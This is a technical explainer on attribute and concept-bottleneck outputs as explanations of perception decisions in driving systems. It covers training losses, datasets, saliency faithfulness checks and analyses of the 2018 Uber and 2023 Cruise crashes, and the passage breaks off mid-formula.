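# Object-attribute outputs as explanations of perception decisions in driving systems

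## What are object-attribute outputs, and what are they meant to explain?

Object-attribute outputs are a neural network's predictions about readable properties of an object in a camera image, such as whether a traffic sign is triangular with a red border or whether a pedestrian's head and legs are visible. In some driving systems, they only accompany the vision network's usual output, which names and locates an object. In others, the network computes its answer from them. Researchers have built such networks mainly to recognise traffic signs, detect pedestrians, and predict a driving action such as "stop" from a view of the road. The outputs are meant to give a person reviewing a decision something to check it against.

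*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides its review of the field into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception normally relies on a detection network, or detector, which is a neural network that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, therefore receives a short record of each object. The record for one pedestrian might contain a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high at a certain place in the image, the class "pedestrian" and the confidence 0.83.

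A planner can work with that record, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to find out what went wrong. Suppose the vehicle passes a 30 km/h sign and the detector reports "speed limit 50" with a confidence of 0.91. The log does not show whether the network recognized the round plate and the red border and then failed on the digit, or whether it relied on something else, such as the kind of road on which 50 signs usually stand. A failure on the digit is plausible because, as Schwalbe and Schels (2020) point out in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, nobody can tell a "3" from a "5" by the lower half alone, so a network whose features cover only that half has no basis for the choice. A missed pedestrian leaves even less to go on, since there is no box, class or score where the person stood.

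### Attributes and the latent space

An attribute here is a property of an object that a person can name and check in the image. Research papers more often use the word "concept", which *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses to mean a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy".

Traffic signs are easy to describe by their attributes because designers assemble them from a small set of parts. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) uses a vocabulary of 11 plate shapes, separate colours for foreground, background and border, and entries for text and printed icons. For pedestrians, body parts are the natural attributes to use. In driving-action prediction, the attributes describe the whole scene. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*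 (2022) pairs attributes such as "Traffic light is red" and "Obstacle: car" with actions such as "Stop" and "Left".

Some attributes describe how useful a detection is and have little to do with its class. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each sign is labeled for whether it is blocked, readable and relevant to the vehicle's own path. These labels help a planner ignore irrelevant signs, but they would not help anyone understand why the network misread a speed limit of 30 as 50.

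Naming an attribute is easier than making sure that a network has learned it. On real roads the octagonal plate and the word "STOP" always occur together, so a network could report "octagon" whenever it finds the word, and ordinary photographs would not expose the mistake. To avoid this problem, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) uses 7,227 generated signs in which shape, colour and symbol vary independently, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a triangular, yellow 100 km/h sign.

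A detector turns an image's pixels into long lists of numbers called feature vectors, which lie in a latent space, and computes its output from them. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) presents a pedestrian detector that turns the image into a grid with a quarter of the original width and height. Each cell of the grid holds 256 numbers between 0 and 1, and the detector works out every pedestrian's position and height from these numbers. Individually, the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Attribute outputs are an attempt to attach readable meaning to the latent space, or to something the network computes from it.

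### Counting right and wrong detections

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. They measure overlap by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Feifel and colleagues count an overlap of at least 0.5 as a match, which is a common threshold. If the shift were 20 pixels, the overlap would be 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and the boxes would not match.

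A detector's box that matches a real object is a true positive. A box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a matching box is a false negative. (The box that sat 20 pixels off therefore counts as two errors, one of each kind.) Now let a set of images contain ten pedestrians, and let the detector draw nine boxes, eight of which match:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
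|---|---|---|
| Recall | true positives / all real objects | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
| Miss rate | false negatives / all real objects | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Precision | true positives / all boxes drawn | 8 / 9 = 0.89 |

All three depend on the confidence a box needs to count. A stricter threshold removes false positives but also discards some real pedestrians. Pedestrian researchers therefore often report a log-average miss rate, which also accounts for the number of false positives per image. They often exclude the hardest cases, too. The "reasonable" setting that Feifel and colleagues describe covers only pedestrians taller than 50 pixels with at most 35% of the body hidden.

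In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran a standard detector on 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. It found 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD, for miss rates of 26.9% and 20.9%. The confidence threshold was only 0.001, so even very weak guesses counted as finds. But the detector had been trained on a general collection of photographs, with no further training on driving scenes, so these rates don't show how many pedestrians a production vehicle would miss.

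### Three questions about one decision

People who ask why an automated vehicle failed may want to know which properties the network picked up from the image, why it gave one answer rather than another, or why the vehicle acted as it did. Two well-documented crashes show how much these questions can differ.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. These classes do not show whether the software had detected legs, a wheel, or a person next to a bicycle. Attributes might have shown this, though the system used radar and lidar, a laser-ranging sensor, as well as cameras. The software's design was part of the reason it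 misclassified her. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

Even a perfect list of attributes would not have explained the other causes of the vehicle's behaviour. IEEE Spectrum reports that while the software classed her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It treated her as static when it classed her as an "unknown object", and as a new object each time the class changed. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds were left. The NTSB found that the design ruled out emergency braking merely to reduce the severity of a crash and relied on the human operator to respond.

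The other crash took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her for about 20 feet, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024), the robotaxi's operator, filed with the California regulator. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes and found that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The vehicle briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track either them or the woman. This was close to an attribute without an object, and a reviewer would want to find a record such as "legs visible, no pedestrian". The vehicle moved forward for a different reason: Cruise stated that it had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact, and its programmed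 response to a side impact was to pull over.

Attribute outputs describe what the network detected, and in some designs they also help explain why it made a particular prediction. The vehicle's actions depend mostly on the planner and the controls, and attributes are only one of several inputs. Driving-action prediction is a partial exception because the network predicts an action, so an explanation of the prediction covers at least the choice to stop or turn.

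### Heatmaps and built-in explanations

The more familiar way to explain a vision network is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that supposedly influenced the output most. Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they are computed with a separate method after the network is finished. An inherently interpretable network is designed so that part of its reasoning can be read without such a method. Feifel and colleagues built their pedestrian detector on this principle, but they say that the stage that turns pixels into feature vectors remains unreadable.

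A heatmap is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it marks the regions that influenced the output and no others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of a minimum condition for faithfulness. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can learn nothing true about the images. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Some of the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any learning. Such a heatmap can look convincing on a photograph of a pedestrian because people expect the evidence to be at the outline.

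These results are from 2018 and concern image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on three detectors of everyday objects and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the heatmap method. Guided Backpropagation did well on one detector and badly on another, although the scoring relied on visual inspection of only 15 detections. They also report an objection by Yona and others, who argued that the original tests depend on the choice of images and proposed a revised version. Some of the methods that failed the original tests pass the revised one.

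*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. GradCAM passed in 2018, yet *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites work on driving in which GradCAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving network never used. Florez-Zela's audit of pedestrian heatmaps reports that faithfulness can also vary with where the data were recorded. For detections of similar, moderate strength, the heatmaps from one widely used method were less faithful on PIE than on JAAD.

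Even a faithful heatmap would have two limits. It shows where the evidence was but not what the network inferred from it, so a bright patch over the digit on a speed sign fits "3" and "5" equally well. It also normally needs a detection to start from, which is why Florez-Zela had to leave every missed pedestrian out of the audit. Attributes attached to a box are likewise missing when the object isn't detected. A design that computes a value for every cell of the image, such as that of Feifel and colleagues, at least provides a value where the missed pedestrian stood.

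### Where an attribute can sit

A network can predict an attribute alongside its answer, from the same internal features as the box and the class, and make no further use of it. It can also predict attributes first and then compute its answer from those predictions alone, as a concept bottleneck model does. Or an attribute can be a learned point in the latent space that stands for "head", for instance, and the network decides by measuring how close an object's feature vector lies to that point.

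An attribute's position in the system determines how much it can explain. If the system outputs "red border" alongside the class, the attribute may be a correct description even if the system chose the class for entirely different reasons. If the attribute serves as a bottleneck or a reference point, the class depends on it by construction, so it is more plausibly a reason for the class. Whether it is one depends on what other information the attribute's values carry, which has to be tested experimentally.

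### Where the idea came from

Interest in attributes predates the deep networks that now detect objects. In 2009 Ali Farhadi and colleagues, in *Describing Objects by Their Attributes*, argued that a recognition system should describe objects as well as name them, so that it could report something useful about an unfamiliar object and point out what was odd about a familiar one. In the same year Christoph Lampert, Hannes Nickisch and Stefan Harmeling used attributes to classify animals for which they had no training pictures. They trained classifiers for attributes such as "striped" on known species, then used a table of each species' attributes to find the unseen species that fitted best. Neither group mainly aimed to explain a network's decisions, but the animal classifier predicted attributes from the image and then the class from those attributes, as a concept bottleneck does.

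The proposal most relevant to this report for building this into cars' perception networks came a decade later, in a plan for a doctoral project. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, first presented in 2019, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) addressed a problem in the car industry. Engineers who verify software need formal requirements, which are hard to write for a network whose internal workings people can't read. Schwalbe and Schmid proposed identifying human-readable concepts inside the network, or enforcing them, as intermediate output. They expected that engineers could then write requirements using those concepts, and that the network would divide into smaller parts that are easier to assess, but they had no results yet. Soon afterwards, Schwalbe and Schels tested the underlying analysis on the digits of speed-limit signs and named pedestrian detection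 as the next, harder case.

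## How does a detector learn to report attributes beside each box?

The simplest way to make a detection network report attributes is to add another set of outputs. The network already has a box head, which predicts where an object is, and a class head, which predicts what it is. Engineers add an attribute head that takes the same internal features as input and train all three heads together.

The detector's backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. For each candidate object, the detector combines the vectors that cover it into one vector, z. From z, the box head computes four numbers for position and size, the class head computes a score for each class, and the attribute head computes a score for each attribute. A sigmoid function maps each attribute score to a value between 0 and 1. A van might get 0.8 for "parked" and 0.1 for "towing". The two values need not add up to 1,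 since a van can be both or neither.

Sharing the backbone saves much memory. In *Detecting 32 Pedestrian Attributes for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mordan, Cord and colleagues (2020) compared one shared network with 32 separate networks, one per attribute. The shared network took 1.6 GB, while the separate ones took 38.4 GB in total, even though they used a smaller backbone. The shared network also predicted the attributes slightly better on average.

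That network predicts every attribute at each cell of the grid, without using candidate boxes. It then groups the cells that seem to belong to the same pedestrian and averages their predictions. It discards the attribute values where it finds no pedestrian, so an engineer who wanted to know what it had computed at the position of a missed pedestrian would have to save the values before that step.

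### The training loss

Training changes the network's weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. With an attribute head, the loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

L = a · L(box) + b · L(class) + c · L(attributes)

The factors a, b and c set how much each part matters. For the attributes, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy, which treats each attribute as a separate yes-or-no question:

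L(attributes) = −(1/M) · Σ m · [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all attributes. For each one, p is the network's prediction, and y is the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mask m is 1 if the attribute has a usable label and 0 otherwise, and M is the number of usable labels.

Suppose the annotator marked the van as parked and not towing but could not see its lights. The prediction of 0.8 for "parked" gives a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and the prediction of 0.1 for "towing" gives −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The lights add nothing, whatever the network predicts, because their mask is 0. The attribute loss is the average of the two remaining terms, about 0.16. If the network had predicted only 0.1 for "parked", that term would have been 2.30, because the loss is much larger for confident mistakes.

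The mask covers attributes that make no sense for an object, such as "towing" for a pedestrian, and those that nobody can see. Without it, annotators would have to enter "no" for a phone hidden behind a parked car, and the network would learn "no phone" from images that don't show whether there is one. Mordan and colleagues leave out the loss for every missing label and for all attributes in background cells.

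Some attributes, such as vehicle form, have more than two possible values. A network with a separate sigmoid for each value can give high scores to both "sedan" and "van" for the same vehicle. Mordan and colleagues avoid this for attributes such as age by using a softmax, which makes the scores for an attribute's values add up to 1.

Each head sends a correction, called a gradient, back to the backbone, and with a long attribute list these gradients add up. Mordan and colleagues found that the sum grew with the number of tasks until training became unstable, and they had to halve the learning rate when they left the sum unscaled. Dividing the whole loss by the number of tasks, T, keeps the backbone stable but slows learning in the individual heads. They instead left each head's own gradient unchanged and divided by √T only where the gradients enter the backbone. This raised the average score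 over all 32 attributes from 36.6 to 38.8 out of 100, whereas dividing the loss by T lowered it to 35.9. They also gave the detection tasks seven times their usual weight so that the many attributes would not crowd out pedestrian detection.

### Vehicles and street scenes in CAR

*CAR* (Cityscapes Attributes Recognition, 2021) adds attributes to 32,729 objects in the street photographs of Cityscapes, an existing dataset. Each category of object has its own list of attributes. Vehicles have attributes for their form, whether they are parked, what their lights are doing and whether they are towing something. Pedestrians have others, such as walking, and some attributes, such as visibility, apply to several categories. Most attributes have more than two values, so a network needs 38 output units for a pedestrian and 41 for a mid-to-large vehicle, according to Metwaly, Kim and colleagues (2022).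 Their network, *GlideNet*, has a separate attribute head for each category.

On CAR, GlideNet reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.781. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true cases the network correctly identifies and the share of false cases it correctly rejects. A network that always outputs "no" gets 0.5, however rare the attribute is, so 0.781 is a little more than halfway between chance and a perfect score. Metwaly and colleagues adapted four earlier methods to the dataset, and these scored between 0.641 and 0.731. GlideNet's mean recall was 0.802, so it missed about a fifth of the attribute values that were present.

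GlideNet would probably perform worse in a vehicle. It takes each object's category and exact outline as inputs, and these tests supplied correct ones, whereas a real detector has to work them out first. The averages may also hide large differences between attributes, so evaluating a planner that relies on "parked" requires the figure for that attribute.

### Pedestrians in JAAD

Mordan and colleagues trained on 40,530 images from 177 videos in JAAD, one of the two driving datasets in the pedestrian audit described earlier. They count 32 attributes: the box itself, two about the future (whether the person intends to cross, and when), ten about current behaviour, such as looking at the vehicle or walking, and nineteen about appearance, such as age, a backpack or a phone.

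The main measure is average precision, which summarises precision over a range of recall levels and runs from 0 to 100. Each value of an attribute is a separate class of pedestrian, so a "looking" pedestrian counts as found only if the box matches and the attribute is right. On the validation images, the network scored 67.3 for detecting pedestrians regardless of attributes, 59.9 for the intention to cross, 48.3 for facing the camera, 34.9 for looking, 28.9 for walking and 22.3 for age.

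These numbers look poor beside GlideNet's, but they come from a harder test, in which every missed pedestrian counts against every attribute. Mordan and colleagues also report a more lenient test on a different set of images, which matches each labelled pedestrian to the nearest detection and uses equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In that test, "looking" scored 76.8 and "walking" 88.8. A developer could therefore truthfully quote 29 or 89 for "walking", depending on whether the figure counts missed pedestrians and on the balance of positive and negative cases. Only the stricter figure comes close to the performance a planner would get in use.

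### Motion and posture in nuScenes

The shortest attribute list, and the one most 3D detectors use, comes from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). The dataset contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 23 object classes and eight attributes. The counts below come from *data card nuScenes*, an online summary of the dataset.

| Object | Attribute | Labels | Share for that kind of object |
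|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | parked | 420,226 | 66% |
| Vehicle | moving | 149,203 | 23% |
| Vehicle | stopped | 65,975 | 10% |
| Cycle | without rider | 17,345 | 70% |
| Cycle | with rider | 7,331 | 30% |
| Pedestrian | moving | 157,444 | 72% |
| Pedestrian | standing | 46,530 | 21% |
| Pedestrian | sitting or lying down | 13,939 | 6% |

The benchmark's average attribute error is 1 minus the attribute accuracy, averaged over the classes that have attributes, which excludes traffic cones and barriers. It counts only detections whose centre lies within 2 metres of a real object of the same class, so a detector can miss half the pedestrians and still have a low attribute error.

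A detector can do fairly well by this measure by guessing. Caesar and colleagues gave two of their baseline detectors no attribute head and assigned each object the most common attribute for its class. The lidar detector had an error of 0.37 and the camera detector had 0.48. Since both guessed the same way, the gap comes from which objects they found and from a rule that sets the error to 1 for any class in which a detector finds too few objects. The best entries to the 2019 challenge had errors of 0.13 and 0.14 and were right on about 86% of the objects they found, compared with 63% for the better guessing detector.

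The entry with 0.13 used only cameras and was a much weaker detector overall than the lidar-based entry with 0.14. Similarly, *nuCarla* (2025), which compares detectors on nuScenes and on simulated data in the same format, reports that a camera-based detector called PETR predicted attributes better than others although it did worse on most other measures. A better detector evidently doesn't always predict attributes better, though a detector that finds only the easy objects also has easier attributes to predict.

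Attribute accuracy has little effect on the overall nuScenes score. Detection precision makes up half the score, and errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes make up a tenth each, so cutting the attribute error from 0.37 to 0.14 adds only 2.3 points out of 100. Research groups that compete on the overall score therefore have little reason to work on attributes. The list of attributes has not grown much either, and *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) still describes them as visibility, activity and pose.

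Most of these attributes also describe motion more than appearance. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on simulated encounters with emergency vehicles. The simulator provides no attribute labels, so the benchmark derives "moving" and "stopped" from an object's speed. Speed alone cannot distinguish a parked car from one waiting at a red light. The detectors, trained on nuScenes, misjudged velocity by more than 3.1 metres per second, far above their usual error, and the attribute errors followed a similar pattern. Like labels for whether a traffic sign is relevant, such motion attributes help a planner more than they explain the object's class.

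### Why the labels are hard to get right

The most obvious difficulty is that some attribute values are rare. Mordan and colleagues left out hand gestures, nods, babies, umbrellas and bicycles because JAAD had too few examples of them, although a driver would want to notice a hand gesture. In nuScenes, only 638 of the 1,166,187 labelled objects are police vehicles, according to *data card nuScenes*, so a detector has few examples of flashing police lights to learn from. Children and wheelchair users are also scarce in driving datasets. A network can ignore such values completely and still score well on average.

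People also disagree about what they see. For CAR, five annotators had to reach a consensus on each label and could choose "Unclear". GlideNet masks the unclear labels in training, as described above. This keeps bad labels out of the loss, but the network never learns to abstain. It will still give an answer for a distant van whose lights five people could not make out. Mordan and colleagues note that their network gives "plausible predictions" for difficult pedestrians without labels. Nobody can check whether those predictions are right, and in use they look the same as any other output.

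Hidden objects cause a related problem when several sensors contribute to a dataset. The nuScenes annotators labelled an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a camera-based network may have to learn "sitting" from a person who is barely visible to the cameras. The dataset also records how much of each object the cameras can see, which engineers can use to set the mask. Mordan and colleagues were stricter and excluded pedestrians who were more than 75% hidden from training.

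Thin objects such as poles fill little of their boxes. Metwaly and colleagues note that a network predicting a pole's colour may therefore give the colour of the wall behind it. To address this, one part of their model, GlideNet, uses only the pixels inside the object's outline. In tests on everyday photographs, with objects that filled less than 35% of their boxes, balanced accuracy was 0.704 with this part and 0.658 without it.

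Other attributes depend on more than the object's own pixels. A car is towing only if it is connected to a second vehicle behind it, and a box drawn tightly around the car leaves out that evidence. Even colour can depend on the surroundings, since a car that looks dark red may be a bright red car in shadow. GlideNet therefore has another part that processes the whole scene. On the same kind of everyday photographs, a version that used only the object and its immediate surroundings reached 0.612. Adding the whole scene raised this to 0.661, adding the object's own pixels raised it to 0.719, and the full network reached 0.737. Metwaly and colleagues report similar behaviour on CAR but give detailed figures only for the photographs. Ordinary attribute heads use the features inside the box, so they are poorly suited to predicting "towing" unless the backbone has already carried information across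 from the neighbouring vehicle.

### Attributes without a fixed list

These networks can report only the attributes that someone chose before training. An open-vocabulary detector accepts a written phrase instead. One part of the network turns the phrase into a vector, another does the same for each region of the image, and the detector reports the regions whose vectors are closest to the phrase's vector. A user can ask for "a van with its hazard lights on" without training a new output unit. Vision-language driving models write a description of the scene, such as "a white van is parked on the right with its hazard lights flashing".

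Phrase matching and written descriptions are both convenient, but they make errors harder to count. A region may match "a van with its hazard lights on" simply because it shows a van. A fair test would check whether that phrase fits better than "a van with its hazard lights off". A written description usually mentions only some attributes, so if it leaves out the lights, they may be off, or the model may have failed to detect them.

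There is no good basis yet for assuming that open-vocabulary detectors report attributes more accurately than an attribute head, even if they can name many more of them. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the nuScenes validation scenes, which contain roughly 122,000 labelled objects. The official nuScenes score gives attributes the same one-tenth weight as before and accepts only the eight fixed attributes, so recognising hazard lights would not raise a detector's score. Published accuracy figures for freely worded attributes on road scenes, comparable to those for CAR or JAAD, are hard to find.

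### A parked van with its hazard lights on

In an invented example, the vehicle approaches a delivery van stopped in its lane, and the class head outputs "van" with a confidence of 0.95. An attribute head with a list like CAR's might add attributes of the van. CAR's closest value to hazard lights is "Emergency".

| Attribute | Output | Possible use by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Form: van | 0.93 | Expect the van to block the view of anyone in front of it |
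| Parked | 0.71 | Consider passing it instead of queuing behind it |
| Lights: emergency | 0.64 | Expect a long stop, and someone getting out |
| Towing | 0.03 | Do not allow extra room for a trailer |

With only a box, a class and a speed of zero, the planner could not tell this van from the last vehicle in a queue. The attributes give it reason to slow down, check the oncoming lane and pass with enough room for an opening door. If the score for "parked" had been 0.2, waiting would have been better.

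However, the planner should not treat these numbers as facts. Hazard lights blink, so a single image may show them dark, and the planner would have to combine several images. It also cannot multiply 0.71 by 0.64 to find the probability that the van is both parked and flashing, because a van with its hazard lights on is more likely to be parked. Parked vehicles outnumber stopped ones by more than six to one in nuScenes, so a network trained on those labels may lean towards "parked" when the image is unclear. If it labels a car queuing at a traffic light as "parked", the planner could pull out and overtake.

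If the class head had reported "bus", the design would still have allowed the attribute head to report "Form: van" at 0.93. Both heads compute their outputs from z, but neither takes the other's output as input, and the loss compares each output only with its own label. A traffic-sign detector could produce the same kind of contradiction, such as "speed limit 50" with "triangular". GlideNet rules out some of these contradictions by using the category to choose which attribute head runs, but the class still doesn't depend on the attributes. If a detector supplied the wrong category, GlideNet would predict values for the wrong list of attributes.

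Training the attribute head changes the shared features, so it may influence the class indirectly. But after training, changing "van" to "bus" in the attribute output, or deleting the attribute head, would not change the class score.

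## How can the network's answer be made to depend on the attributes?

A concept bottleneck model, unlike a detector with an attribute head, computes its answer from the image's predicted attributes alone, so the answer can change only if the attribute values change.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the network as two functions. The attribute predictor, g, turns an image x into k numbers, one per attribute. The label predictor, f, turns those k numbers into the answer:

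answer = f(g(x))

Almost any image network can take this form if engineers resize one of its layers to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict one attribute. The layers up to and including that one make up g, and the rest make up f, which is usually much smaller. Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks outside driving. One network identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, with a single layer of weights as f. The other graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten attributes such as bone spurs.

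An ordinary network may already encode the attributes, and engineers can try to extract them after training with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal features as input. On the birds, probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. As with an attribute head, changing a probe's output does not affect the network's answer.

### A roadwork sign without its symbol

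Suppose a bottleneck for traffic signs uses only four attributes. A European roadwork sign is a white triangle with a red border and a construction symbol. A yield sign is also a white triangle with a red border, but it has no symbol. The vehicle passes a roadwork sign, and the attribute predictor almost misses the symbol:

| Attribute | Predicted value | Roadwork sign | Yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
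| White | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| Red border | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Triangular | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| Construction symbol | 0.20 | yes | no |

A network with hard attributes passes only a yes or a no for each attribute to the label predictor. With a cut-off at 0.5, the predictor receives yes, yes, yes and no, which is exactly the description of a yield sign.

Soft attributes pass on the probabilities themselves, or the raw scores behind them. Suppose the label predictor is linear and has learned to separate the two signs like this:

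score(roadwork) − score(yield) = 8 · symbol − 4

The other three attributes cancel out because both signs have them. A value of 0.20 gives a difference of −2.4, which a softmax over the two classes turns into a probability of 0.08 for roadwork, so the answer is still "yield". If the symbol's value had been 0.45, the probability of roadwork would have been 0.40, and the output would have shown that the decision was close. A hard attribute would have turned 0.45 into "no", and the probability would have been 0.02.

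An engineer reviewing the error can set the symbol to 1 and rerun f without the image. The difference becomes +4, the probability of roadwork rises to 0.98, and the answer is correct. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. Here the right attributes led to the right class, so the error was in the attribute predictor. If the answer had remained "yield", the engineer would have had to check the label predictor or the attribute list.

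The choice of attributes matters a good deal in this example. A yield sign's triangle points down and a roadwork sign's points up, so adding a fifth attribute, "points down", would make their descriptions differ in two places. Missing the symbol would then no longer be enough to turn one description into the other.

Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not in the world. Setting the symbol's value to 0 shows what the network would answer if it had not detected the symbol. If someone painted over the symbol on the actual sign, the other predictions might change too.

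### Training the two halves

Engineers can train g and f in three ways. In the table, x is a training image, c is its correct attributes and y is its correct answer. The losses L(answer) and L(attributes) measure how far a prediction, the first argument, is from the correct value. Training sums these losses over all images.

| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L(attributes)(g(x), c) | L(answer)(f(c), y) |
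| Sequential | L(attributes)(g(x), c) | L(answer)(f(g(x)), y), after g is finished |
| Joint | L(answer)(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L(attributes)(g(x), c) | the same loss, at the same time |

With independent training, f learns from perfect attribute values, including that a roadwork sign has a symbol. On the road, it then receives a value of 0.20 for the symbol, which was not in its training data.

Sequential training lets f adapt to such values. If g tends to give only 0.3 for symbols on distant signs, f can learn that even 0.3 is evidence of roadwork. Training f doesn't alter the attributes, because g is already fixed.

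In joint training, the error in the answer also changes g, so training can adjust the attributes to get more answers right. The factor λ limits this. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose k middle units need not mean anything, and when λ is very large, the result approaches sequential training. Joint training can cause leakage, in which an attribute's value also carries information about the class that is unrelated to the attribute's meaning. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that training on the class caused leakage in a bottleneck for bird photographs.

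Problems can start with the attribute labels. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so that if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. Traffic signs could also be labelled by class, which takes almost no work because the official catalogue fixes what each sign looks like. But a roadwork sign with mud over its symbol would still have the label "construction symbol: yes", and g would learn to predict a symbol that the image doesn't show. For the knee X-rays, by contrast, radiologists had assessed the attributes in each image.

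### What corrections achieved

To measure how much interventions help, Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting the network by replacing predicted attributes with the dataset's labels. For the X-rays, correcting two of the ten attributes cut the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, large gains came only after several groups of attributes were corrected. The order was random, so many of these corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

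The training method affected how much corrections helped. On the X-rays, the independently trained network graded most accurately once all the attributes were correct, but slightly less accurately than the others without corrections. With joint training and a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the units no longer matched their names well, which made the true values the wrong input for f. Corrections also helped a single-layer f less than a three-layer one, which Koh and colleagues could not explain.

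Raw scores are awkward to correct because they have no fixed value for a definite "yes". In the bird networks with sequential and joint training, Koh and colleagues set a corrected attribute's score to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data for "yes" and to the 5th percentile for "no". When the networks passed on probabilities instead, the corrected value could be entered directly and corrections worked better, but without corrections the networks made somewhat more mistakes than they did with raw scores.

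These results are optimistic because they assume that the person never gets an attribute wrong, as Koh and colleagues say of the bird results. In a moving car, nobody would have time to correct a traffic sign's predicted attributes. Interventions are more useful to engineers investigating a recorded error, who can try several corrections on it.

### Reasons for a driving action

Most published uses of the idea in driving predict an action, and most of them leave some route around the attributes.

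The usual dataset is BDD-OIA, which Xu, Yang and colleagues compiled from 22,924 five-second clips of busy traffic for *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Crowd workers labelled each clip by choosing from four actions (forward, stop or slow down, left, right) and 21 reasons, and several of each can apply at once. The reasons refer to objects in a broad sense, as in "Traffic light is green", "Road is clear" or "Obstacle: person". Some are reasons against an action, such as "Obstacles on the right lane". The labels are very uneven, with 7,805 cases of "Traffic light is green" but only 150 of "No lane on the left".

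Xu and colleagues' own network is not a bottleneck. A standard detector proposes objects, and a selector keeps the ten that seem to matter most for the action. The last layers combine the features of these objects with features of the whole scene and output the actions and the reasons side by side. The loss is a sum:

L = L(actions) + λ · L(reasons)

The reasons come from what is effectively an attribute head, so correcting one would not change the action. Xu and colleagues argue that training on the reasons teaches the network why a car has to stop, and it did improve the predicted actions. The improvement is good evidence that the reasons shaped the shared features, but it doesn't show that a particular "stop" came from the reason listed next to it.

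*InAction* (Jing, Xia and colleagues) makes much the same criticism. In one of its examples, the network outputs the reasons "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car" and the action "forward", but nothing that explains how the two reasons led to that action. The paper also finds the 21 reasons too coarse, since whether an obstacle in the right lane prevents a right turn depends on its position and distance.

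Their own network predicts the action twice and adds the two predictions. It computes one from the predicted reasons and learned prototypes, which are reference points in the latent space with no preset meaning. It computes the other directly from visual features. Correcting a reason would therefore change only part of the sum, and the rest could outweigh that change.

Sawada and Nakamura's *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* comes closer to a true bottleneck. Its middle layer has 30 units for BDD-OIA, of which 21 stand for the labelled reasons. The network learns the other nine without labels, and they are meant to capture what drivers know but don't put into words. These nine are hard to name. For example, Sawada and Nakamura's map of the image regions behind one of them covered a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front.

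The nine extra units are not the only way around the named reasons. The network computes the score for an action as a weighted sum of the unit values:

score = Σ weight(x) · value(x)

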